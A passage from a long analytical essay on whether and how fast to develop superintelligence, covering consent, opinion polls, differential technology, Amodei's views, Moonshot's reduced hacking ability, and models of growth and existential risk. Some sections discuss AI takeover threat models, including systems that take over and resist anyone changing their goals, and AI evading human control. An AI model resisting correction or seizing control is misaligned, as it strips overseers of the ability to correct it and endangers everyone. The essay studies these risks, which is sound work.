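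Taken literally, the standard is impossible to meet, since requiring consent from everyone affected gives each person a veto. No country could build a dam, an airport or a power station, because at least one person living nearby would refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that anything weaker than a veto isn't really informed consent, because people can't opt out. Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, doesn't suit large engineering projects.

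He asks for democratic consent instead. This would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2025 he saw neither. The 2026 American midterms came a little closer. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centers became prominent in major races. But a voter can oppose a data center over electricity bills without having thought about extinction.

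Defenders of fast progress could reply that Americans elected a president who rejects a slowdown, and that democracies consent through elections. This is a fair point about procedure, but few people chose a president on this issue, and Americans can't consent on behalf of people in India or Brazil. An agreement among many governments, after public debate in each country, would come closer to consent.

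The strongest answer to the argument from consent is that people who die waiting didn't consent to the delay either, so if going ahead needs everyone's agreement, holding back should too. More called aging and death the "serial extinction of humanity", and Kurzweil asked whether we should tell millions of cancer patients that we are canceling the research that might save them.

Resisters usually answer that a disease kills the patient, whereas a company that launches a lethal system kills its victims. This defends an engineer who declines to build AI, but a government that bans it does something more serious, because it prevents other people from attempting a rescue. Preventing a rescue can still be right. If a man is driving his dying wife to the hospital at a hundred miles an hour through a crowded street, she can accept the danger for herself but not for the pedestrians, so the police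 should stop the car even if the delay might kill her.

Unlike the pedestrians, who gain nothing from the drive, almost everyone could gain from a superintelligence that worked. When the same people bear the risk and share the benefit, it seems reasonable to let them decide together. The argument from consent therefore doesn't support a permanent ban. If a well-informed majority of the world voted to accept a stated risk, the argument would be much weaker, although someone would still have to represent children. Until something like that happens, it remains a strong argument against companies making the decision themselves.

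### The 2025 statement and public opinion

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and under control, and there was "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon all signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

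The statement gives no probability of disaster and no plan for enforcement, which helps explain how such different people could sign it. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can support it as easily as Yudkowsky can, but the two might disagree about when its conditions had been met.

Polls suggest that the public buy-in doesn't exist in the United States. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey whose respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarizes the answers. Three polls from 2026 covered related questions: AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and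 a newer Bryson Gillette survey, described in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% said never, or not until proven safe and controllable; 5% said as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Whether companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled | 82% agreed |
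| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Whether they oppose companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed it |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% said too fast, 8% too slowly |

The wording makes a large difference. The question about whether companies should show they can control something before they build it may have got the highest figure because it is easy to agree with. People in the 2025 survey also read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, which may have made them more cautious. But they read about its possible benefits too, and 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it.

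The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between policies. They chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but chose mandatory safety standards over a ban by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most Americans therefore seem to want something milder than Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

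The gap may be smaller than it looks. The standards in the AI Policy Institute's question would require companies to address extreme risks, including AI that evades human control. If no company knows how to address those risks for a superintelligence, a government that strictly enforced the standards would have to forbid building one for now.

Many people who oppose superhuman AI also expect it to come. In the 2025 survey, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, but 67% thought somebody would. Only 23% expected governments or technical obstacles to prevent it.

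## The case for accepting that AI will come and shaping how it comes

Some people take a middle position between welcoming superhuman AI and trying to stop it. They treat its arrival as given but think we can still influence what kind of AI companies build, which other technologies come first and how good the safeguards are.

### Building the defenses first

The position's main idea comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfectly enforced ban is good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. Bostrom argued that people have more influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, than over whether they develop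 at all. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from the dangerous ones.

His example from biology is to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Even if the defenses and the weapons are both bound to arrive, the order matters, because an engineered germ will kill far fewer people if a vaccine already exists.

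The principle doesn't settle whether to hasten AI or slow it. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other dangers. Someone who considers AI the greatest danger can use the same principle to argue for slowing it. Slowing a technology can also take force. Bostrom thought that if a country went ahead with a technology that could destroy humanity and didn't regulate it adequately, other countries could override its sovereignty to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares now propose something similar for data centers.

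Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more weight on hastening defenses. He first set out his view in an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. He develops it further in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to build quickly, but to favor technologies that defend rather than attack, and that spread power rather than concentrate it.

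Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. A software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it, and within weeks anyone with ordinary medical equipment can make a vaccine from free instructions. At first most people rely only on filtered air. Then about 60% follow the basic advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when infected, and the outbreak is over in two months. These measures could be enough. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and air filters halve this to two. If 60% of infected people then infect nobody, each case leads to only 0.8 new ones on average, so the outbreak shrinks.

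Such a defense works even if many people ignore it, whereas one laboratory can defeat a ban on engineering viruses. This is the best reason to put defense first. Buterin also opposes slowing technology in general, because whoever cheats most will get ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked with nuclear weapons so far but doesn't think it can work forever.

A defense against a superintelligence is much harder to specify than an air filter against viruses. We know roughly how viruses spread, but a system far more intelligent than us might attack in a way nobody had prepared for. There may also be too little time. Buterin says the most compelling objection to his first essay came from people who expected superintelligence in about six years, which is not long enough to build all these defenses.

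He has two answers. The first is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips could require weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a particular company. A person can therefore oppose slowing technology in general and still want a way to slow AI.

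### Amodei's case for going ahead carefully

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* applies similar reasoning to the race his own company is in. He read Joy's essay when it came out and says it affected him deeply, but he rejects giving up whole areas of technology. He considers it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so almost as fast. If every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI is worth so much to them and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop.

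Amodei does see a way to slow down slightly. Democracies could deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thinks this would hold those countries back by a few years at most, until they could make their own chips. Democracies could then use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. With a three-year lead, for example, they could take up to two extra years and still be at least one year ahead. Their laws would have to cover all their companies, or the companies would use up the time racing one another. (Bostrom's brief pause before deployment also depends on such a lead.) Amodei wants limited rules for now, and stronger ones if evidence of imminent and concrete danger appears. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively.

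If export controls can delay a rival state for years without its consent, as Amodei's plan assumes, his premise that nobody could substantially slow AI is harder to maintain. The controls wouldn't bind the United States and would become less effective over time, but they show that even if AI is simple to build, governments can withhold something it requires. Amodei also calls the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling. The belief that AI is unstoppable can be self-fulfilling too, particularly when the head of a leading AI company spreads it. By September he was arguing that progress must slow, so he seems to have come to think there was more choice than he did in January.

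Häggström complains that Amodei gives an almost overwhelming list of ways AI could go wrong and then insists that pushing forward is the only option. He also thinks Amodei caricatures the people who want to stop. Amodei accuses some of them of talking like science fiction, but Häggström asks how anyone could discuss the AI Amodei himself expects, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", without sounding that way.

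The complaint is slightly unfair, because Amodei does propose a slower pace and argues that a halt would fail. But he considers very few alternatives. The most important one is an agreement that includes China, and he dismisses it in a sentence, saying he can't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop.

Häggström also objects to how Amodei answers the theory that capable AI will tend to seek power. Amodei writes that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei has learned something reassuring from work in the laboratory, he should explain what it is. Amodei does report one finding, that AI models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from rather than pursuing a single goal. This weakens the simplest argument that AI will seek power, but it is only mildly reassuring,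 since Amodei adds that a model could become destructive for stranger reasons, such as concluding that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else.

### What Moonshot removed from its model

A recent case shows how much a developer can change by shaping a model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it once the company publishes its files. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It then measured the effect with a test of exploiting real software flaws:

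| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The result is encouraging in some ways. Moonshot gave up a dangerous ability in the middle of a race, and the released model still came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. The released model failed 19% of hacking tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5%. Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own figures, it succeeded, since DeepSeek's model was already better at hacking than the one Moonshot released, whereas the uncut version would have raised the limit by almost five points.

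But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Without the cuts, its score would have risen by 57 points, and the cuts prevented only about a sixth of that rise. Finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, so training a model to program better will usually make it better at hacking too. The cuts also matter less to an attacker who has several targets. If each attempt independently has an 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts will succeed 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the uncut version. Attackers can also use DeepSeek's model instead, or try to train the missing knowledge back into Moonshot's, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

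General progress made the new model much more dangerous than the old one, and Moonshot's choice offset only some of that increase. Anyone who accepts rapid progress and relies on shaping it needs safeguards that improve faster than progress adds danger.

### Could safety work do harm?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that a weak safeguard may be worse than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her get higher first. A kind onlooker should therefore refuse, so that she breaks a few bones instead of dying.

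Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument describes a real problem in AI: training on people's ratings made chatbots better behaved, which also helped companies sell them and pay for stronger ones. It doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

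Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. An optimist denies that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer doesn't help, since it only delays the next one until AI is stronger. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They see obstacles to this, because safety depends on fallible people and devices and requires precision, while almost any use of great power can do damage. If AI helps with safety, attack and defense may stay roughly balanced, but a brief lapse could still be disastrous.

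These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure stays at 10% a year, the chance of avoiding failure for 50 years is about 0.5%, but if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 81%. Premise 1 therefore depends on the yearly risk not falling quickly, which an optimist disputes.

The definition of failure causes another difficulty. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a failure is any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. A higher threshold would make failure more important to prevent but less certain to happen. They define the climber's failure as a fatal fall, which doesn't fit their own example. The point of refusing the chalk there is that an early fall only breaks bones.

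Mitigation means softening the fall, as with a net below the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they doubt that mitigation could keep up with a very powerful system, and they warn that it might postpone failures until AI is more dangerous. They do concede that fixing handles to the rock "could be a great idea". The climber would get higher, but she could also grab the handles as she fell, so a higher fall would not have to be a worse one. Some AI safety measures are like these handles. A reliable way to detect and shut down a misbehaving system might encourage companies to build stronger ones, but it would also limit the damage when one failed.

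Premise 2 also fails above a certain height, because once a fall is sure to kill the climber, climbing higher can't make it much worse. Likewise, if an AI system can already kill everyone, delaying its failure can hardly increase the harm, unless a stronger system would do something worse than kill us. Cappelen and colleagues mention that possibility. They also accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough that a failure might cause that much damage. People who think AI will soon be that dangerous therefore have the least reason to withhold safety work.

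The argument is weakest where it considers only the first failure. A holist replies that we should care about the total harm. In one of the paper's own examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack much bigger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and that an early one might lead people to prevent them. That is possible, but the argument then depends on how likely it is.

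To see this, suppose that an early accident would kill 10,000 people and a later one a million. Safety work prevents the early accident. Let a be the chance that it also prevents the later one, and let s be the chance that the early accident would have shocked people into preventing the later one. The expected deaths are

with safety work: (1 − a) × 1,000,000

without safety work: 10,000 + (1 − s) × 1,000,000

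Safety work is therefore better if a > s − 0.01. Premise 1 amounts to setting a at 0, and looking only at the first failure amounts to setting s at 1, as if one accident would end the danger for good. But an AI company that has an accident can fix the fault and continue from the same level of capability, unlike a climber who falls.

Nobody knows s, but there is little reason to think it is close to 1. An attack on computer systems by a swarm of OpenAI's agents helped persuade Amodei that progress must slow, but development continued. An accident that killed 10,000 people would surely have a greater effect. Even so, Cappelen and colleagues themselves call it somewhat naive to think that a severe failure would end all climbing forever, and a milder one would be even less likely to end it.

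Two of the three, Cappelen and Hawthorne, return to this choice in *AI Survival Stories*. They suggest using accidents to win support for a ban if that is humanity's best hope, and trying very hard to prevent accidents if reliable oversight is. People can do both by preventing the accidents they can and learning from the rest. It would be much harder to justify letting 10,000 people die as a warning to others, even if s were larger than a. Cappelen and colleagues think it "a bit desperate" to escape their argument by rejecting premise 4, but many people would reject that premise in this case.

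The argument is more useful for choosing which safety work to do. Someone who wants to shape AI should be wary of a technique that mainly makes AI easier to sell, because it can help make AI more powerful. Air filters and vaccines, by contrast, protect people without doing so. The argument also gives no reason to oppose a pause, since a pause keeps AI from advancing further. Cappelen and colleagues say that, if they are right, the policy consequences could include banning some AI research or restricting hardware.

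## Whether faster progress lowers or raises the total risk to humanity

People already have nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses. Advanced AI might help them deal with both, so delaying it could be dangerous. This possibility matters most on the impersonal view, because extinction would destroy so large a future that almost no other effect of the pace of progress counts.

### Why risk matters more than delay

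*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with a calculation that seems to favor faster progress. Our local supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

But galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, and so would one extra percentage point of extinction risk. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. The argument doesn't favor slowness as such. It favors whatever pace gives humanity the best chance of surviving, which could be a fast one. (It also assumes that AI successors wouldn't make the future about as good.)

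These huge numbers depend on the danger eventually passing. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, forever, it can expect to last about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk to 19% adds only about five years. The philosopher David Thorstad raised this problem. According to a forum summary of his *High risk, low reward*, reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will later become very low. Some of the best arguments for speed rely on the same assumption.

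### When bringing everything forward gains anything

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers a burst of progress that leaves science, wealth, institutions and moral understanding permanently one year ahead of where they would have been. He shows that whether this would be good depends on how humanity ends, even though people in every later year would live a little better.

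Suppose progress jumps ahead by a year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when an asteroid strikes, it skips a year at today's standard of living and gets an extra year at the final standard, which may be much higher. But if progress itself causes the end, perhaps through the invention of a weapon, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity gets nothing in return for the year it skipped. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

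He doesn't conclude that progress is bad. Suppose the final years will be ten times as good as the present one, and let q be the chance that the end date is fixed. Advancing progress loses one present year for certain and gains a final year with probability q, so it is worthwhile if

q × 10 > 1, which means q > 10%

Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress. He puts the risk of natural extinction below one in 1,000 per century, so q is roughly the chance that humanity survives its own inventions and lasts until something outside its control ends it. Someone who thinks q is well above 10% can favor advancing everything by a year, as long as doing so doesn't lower q.

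### The risk of staying and the risk of crossing

The speed of progress can affect how likely a disaster is, as well as when it happens. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals on alert. A transition risk arises once, when the world moves from one technological stage to the next.

Suppose that some stage of technology carries a hazard rate of 0.2%, meaning that there is a 0.2% chance of extinction in each year that humanity gets to. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is

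1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Suppose humanity is in a dangerous stage of development that carries an existential risk of about 0.2% a year. The total risk is about 18% if the stage lasts 100 years and 9.5% if it lasts 50. If the stage also ends with a single step that carries a 10% risk whenever people take it, going faster doesn't change the risk of that step, but it still lowers the total from about 26% over 100 years to 19% over 50.

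The faster route loses some or all of its advantage if rushing makes the step more dangerous. If rushing raises the risk of the step from 10% to 15%, the faster route is still slightly safer, with a total risk of 23%. If rushing raises it to 25%, the faster route's total risk is 32% and the slower route is safer. The two routes are equally dangerous when the risk of a rushed step is about 19%.

### How growth could make the world safer

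Leopold Aschenbrenner, who criticized Cowen for being too relaxed about AI, has also helped to build the most developed argument that progress makes humanity safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with two assumptions. The hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, and technology passes through the same stages in the same order at any speed. The danger humanity faces is then a sum over all the stages:

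cumulative risk = sum of (hazard rate at each stage × years spent there)

The chance of surviving is e raised to the power of minus the cumulative risk, which is the hazard rate summed over time. Under these assumptions, faster progress lowers the cumulative risk because humanity spends fewer years at each technological stage. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain, so faster progress can't make things worse.

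People living through a period of fast progress would notice the danger rising from year to year and might blame the speed, even though it was getting them to safety sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. Each year might be safer than now, but humanity would have to go through the last century's nuclear standoffs again. If such setbacks happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

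Unlike the argument so far, their second model gives a reason to expect that technology will eventually become safe, because it treats safety as a luxury. Giving up a tenth of its income for safety would leave a poor society hungry, but a rich society would hardly notice and has more to lose. The model has a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by paying for pandemic monitoring or banning a risky product. New technology makes the world more dangerous unless the planner responds. At first, responding isn't worth the lost consumption, so the hazard rate rises. Later, when society is richer, the planner gives up enough consumption to make the rate fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some find that pollution follows one, rising as a country industrializes and falling once people can afford to clean up.

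In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1, as most economists think it is. γ is Jones's measure of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Humanity can have this chance even if the planner cares little about the distant future. Faster growth also lowers risk before it arrives, because a planner who expects a better future has more to protect.

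Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through an example in which the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today. It starts to fall in about 25 years, but very slowly, eventually by only about 0.4% of its value each year. Humanity's chance of surviving is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a real gain, and an enormous one on the impersonal view. But a one-off risk of just 1.1% from rushing to get ten years ahead would cancel the whole gain.

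### What the growth argument leaves out

The simple result applies only when everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. With their numbers, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving if the dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows in proportion to time.

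AI progress in 2026 looks unbalanced. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but legislatures and treaty negotiations do not appear to have sped up similarly.

The model also assumes that the hazard rate would fall if the planner stopped raising consumption and spent all further growth on safety. That is plausible for pandemics, where people know roughly what to buy, but less clear for superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to align at any price. Thorstad made a related objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, in which the danger came from consumption. According to the summary of his paper, he thinks technology itself plausibly drives the worst risks. In the later model the hazard depends on technology, but the model still assumes that safety spending is effective.

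Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also assumes that a single planner sets policy, but countries compete. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft pointed out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that getting richer doesn't remove this fear. Tan applies a similar idea to AI in *The Suicide Region*. Under standard investment theory, investors should wait when a project is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are both speeding up, which Tan explains as a race to act before the other does. A planner who controlled both countries would have no such reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a bad enough policy failure could reverse their result. They also say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since faster growth lowers risk in their model largely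 by bringing strict regulation sooner.

A reader in another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, asked what follows if humanity is still at the foot of a very high mountain of risk, which further technological progress would mean climbing. Perhaps it would be better never to climb. But staying at the foot is also risky. If the risk there were 0.01% a year, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 years, which is a long time to most people but very little compared with a billion years. On the impersonal view, crossing the mountain would eventually be worthwhile, even at poor odds.

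The existential risk of staying at the current level of technology is a reason not to pause AI development forever, but it doesn't justify proceeding immediately, because a short pause is much less dangerous than a permanent one. If that risk is 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds about 1%. If people used those ten years to lower the risk of the transition to advanced AI from 20% to 15%, the total risk would be about 16%, and the pause would be well worth it.

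### When speed itself is dangerous

Some technologies are more dangerous to develop than to have. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk grow with the pace of progress raised to some power, ζ. Doubling the pace halves the time needed for a given advance but multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. The total risk of making that advance therefore changes by a factor of

2^ζ / 2 = 2^(ζ − 1)

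If ζ is 1, the pace of progress doesn't change the total risk. Jones in effect assumes this in his model of AI, where each step of progress carries the same risk however quickly people take it. Doubling the pace cuts the total risk by about 29% if ζ is 0.5 and doubles it if ζ is 2.

Faster progress is more likely to lower the total risk if a planner responds to it by spending more on safety. Once that spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as ζ is below a higher threshold, which is 5 with the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. They warn readers not to rely much on this result, because their formula lets one safety measure cover any number of experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses works like that, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A reliable method for identifying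 a system's goals might work on every model, but testers have to examine each new model separately, and they have less time for each when companies release models faster.

In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Growth could still be too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in a business newsletter, quotes their statement that the safest rate can be finite when faster experimentation makes the danger rise disproportionately. But its message to executives, that "pausing does not reduce danger when danger is already embedded", doesn't follow. A pause reduces the total danger whenever it lowers the danger of the next step by more than the danger added by waiting.

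### Which kind of risk AI is

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, classifies superintelligence as a transition risk, meaning one that stops accumulating soon after launch. By then, the superintelligence either has caused a catastrophe or is aligned and powerful enough to remove most other dangers. On this view, an early launch does not reduce the danger from AI itself, and its only safety benefit is less time exposed to other dangers.

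The benefit of spending less time exposed to other dangers seems small. McAleese guesses that launching a superintelligence in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the existential risk for about the next century at one in six, of which AI accounted for ten percentage points, so other dangers add less than 0.1 points a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes more than ten times as much risk as it adds. The last few points of AI risk are probably harder to remove than the first few, but waiting could still lower the total risk even if McAleese's guess is far too high.

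These yearly averages leave out another drawback of delay. Synthetic biology and nanotechnology may bring transition risks of their own. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could guide humanity through those transitions, so people would face only one of the three without its help. This is a good reason not to delay AI indefinitely, but it does not support faster progress if developing AI early makes the AI transition itself much more dangerous.

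Whether faster progress lowers or raises the total risk depends on what kind of work makes AI safe. If Bostrom is right that safety research speeds up once a capable system exists, faster progress brings forward safety knowledge as well as danger, and reaching that system a year sooner may sacrifice little safety. But some safety work takes calendar time, because people have to notice failures that develop slowly, check one another's results, write laws and build institutions that can enforce them. Faster progress becomes more dangerous the more safety depends on this slower work.

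AI also has some features of a state risk. As long as many companies run powerful systems that they can't fully control, each year brings a new chance of an accident or a deliberate attack. That could be a reason to get through this period quickly, but the argument is stronger once the systems exist and nobody can withdraw them. If companies haven't yet built the most dangerous systems, speeding up brings the dangerous period closer, and holding back keeps the yearly risk from rising.

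### How long to wait

A simple rule combines the two kinds of risk. Bostrom credits it to a 2021 model by Binder, which weighs the background danger of waiting against the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. Let h be the background hazard rate and p(t) the risk of catastrophe if developers launch after t years. If a successful launch removes all other existential risk, humanity's chance of surviving is

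S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

The first part is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting shrinks the first and raises the second. The best time to launch is when the two effects balance:

(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) = h

People should wait to launch AI until the annual percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch falls to the annual risk of existential catastrophe from other causes. Until then, another year of safety work improves humanity's chances more than that year's other dangers reduce them.

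Take the same figures as in Bostrom's worked example, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls continuously at 10% a year, and add a background hazard of 0.1% a year. In the first year of waiting, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to about 82%, a proportional gain of over 2%, compared with a loss of 0.1%. The gain shrinks as the remaining risk does. The rule gives

p = h/(h + 0.1) = 0.001/0.101 ≈ 1%

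t = (1/0.1) × ln(0.2/0.0099) ≈ 30 years

Launching at once would give humanity an 80% chance of surviving. Waiting 30 years raises it to about 96%.

When only the lifespans of present people count, the same starting risk and rate of safety progress give a wait of 0.3 years. The wait is shorter mainly because each year an individual in that model has a 2.5% chance of dying, while humanity, which replaces the people who die, has a 0.1% chance of dying out. The two views conflict seriously. In Bostrom's model, waiting 30 years reduces the life expectancy of people alive today from 1,120 years to about 680, since about half of them die before the launch.

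The best wait also depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence and how fast safety improves. With a starting risk of 20%, the rule gives:

| Background hazard per year | Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 30 years | 1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9 years | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 years | 9% |
| 2.5% | 10% | None | 20% |

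Someone who accepts the impersonal view can therefore favor an immediate launch only if they believe that the world is extremely dangerous without superintelligence or that waiting hardly makes the launch safer. An extinction risk of 2.5% a year would give humanity only about an 8% chance of surviving another century.

The danger of waiting should also include the chance that somebody less careful launches first. In the worked example, if a reckless rival's system would carry a 50% risk, a careful developer should launch at once when the chance of being overtaken is above about 6% a year. This reason to hurry would disappear if all developers had to wait.

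### If the danger outlasts the launch

Binder's rule treats a successful launch as the end of the danger. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do not. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and they describe two ways in which it could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. It might take over with bad goals, or it might take over with good goals that later go wrong and that nobody can correct. The total risk is

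p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are bad from the start, and p₄ the chance that goals which start out good can't be corrected later. If all four are one half, the risk is about 19%. In one of the more hopeful scenarios, AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, but p₃ and p₄ are only 10% each. The risk is still about 15%, and almost half of it comes from systems that were aligned when they took over. Such a system might, for example, keep pursuing rapid growth after the side effects had become deadly, and resist anyone who tried to change its goals.

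Growiec and Prettner then ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid these outcomes. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low, and might refuse to build the AI if nobody could remove the risk completely. As in Jones's model, building it can still be worthwhile if well-being has no upper limit, but even then the planner would pay a large amount for safety. They conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety.

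Their probabilities are illustrations, not estimates. Their model also assumes that growth can explode only if AI takes over the important decisions, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. This assumption makes refusing to build AI look more attractive because it excludes the possibility that people could stay in charge and still get most of the medical and economic benefits, which would be better than either gambling on a takeover or giving up the technology. Their results also concern whether to build AI and how much to spend on safety, not when to launch it.

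But a lasting danger does affect the timing. Suppose that a successful launch only halves the background hazard, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, and that the aim is for humanity to last as long as possible. The condition from Bostrom's model of individual lifespans then applies to humanity as a whole, with these hazards in place of the two death rates:

p = (0.001 − 0.0005)/(0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.5%

The best time to wait before launching superintelligence increases from 30 years to 37. If superintelligence did not change the hazard, launching it would not make humanity last longer, whatever the date, and people would need some other reason to build it.

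## Whether history shows that useful technologies cannot be stopped

Waiting 30 years for a safer superintelligence is possible only if people can hold back a technology that companies and governments badly want. Many people think history rules this out. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the strongest recent case for that view. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". Their financial interest in persuading readers doesn't show that they are wrong.

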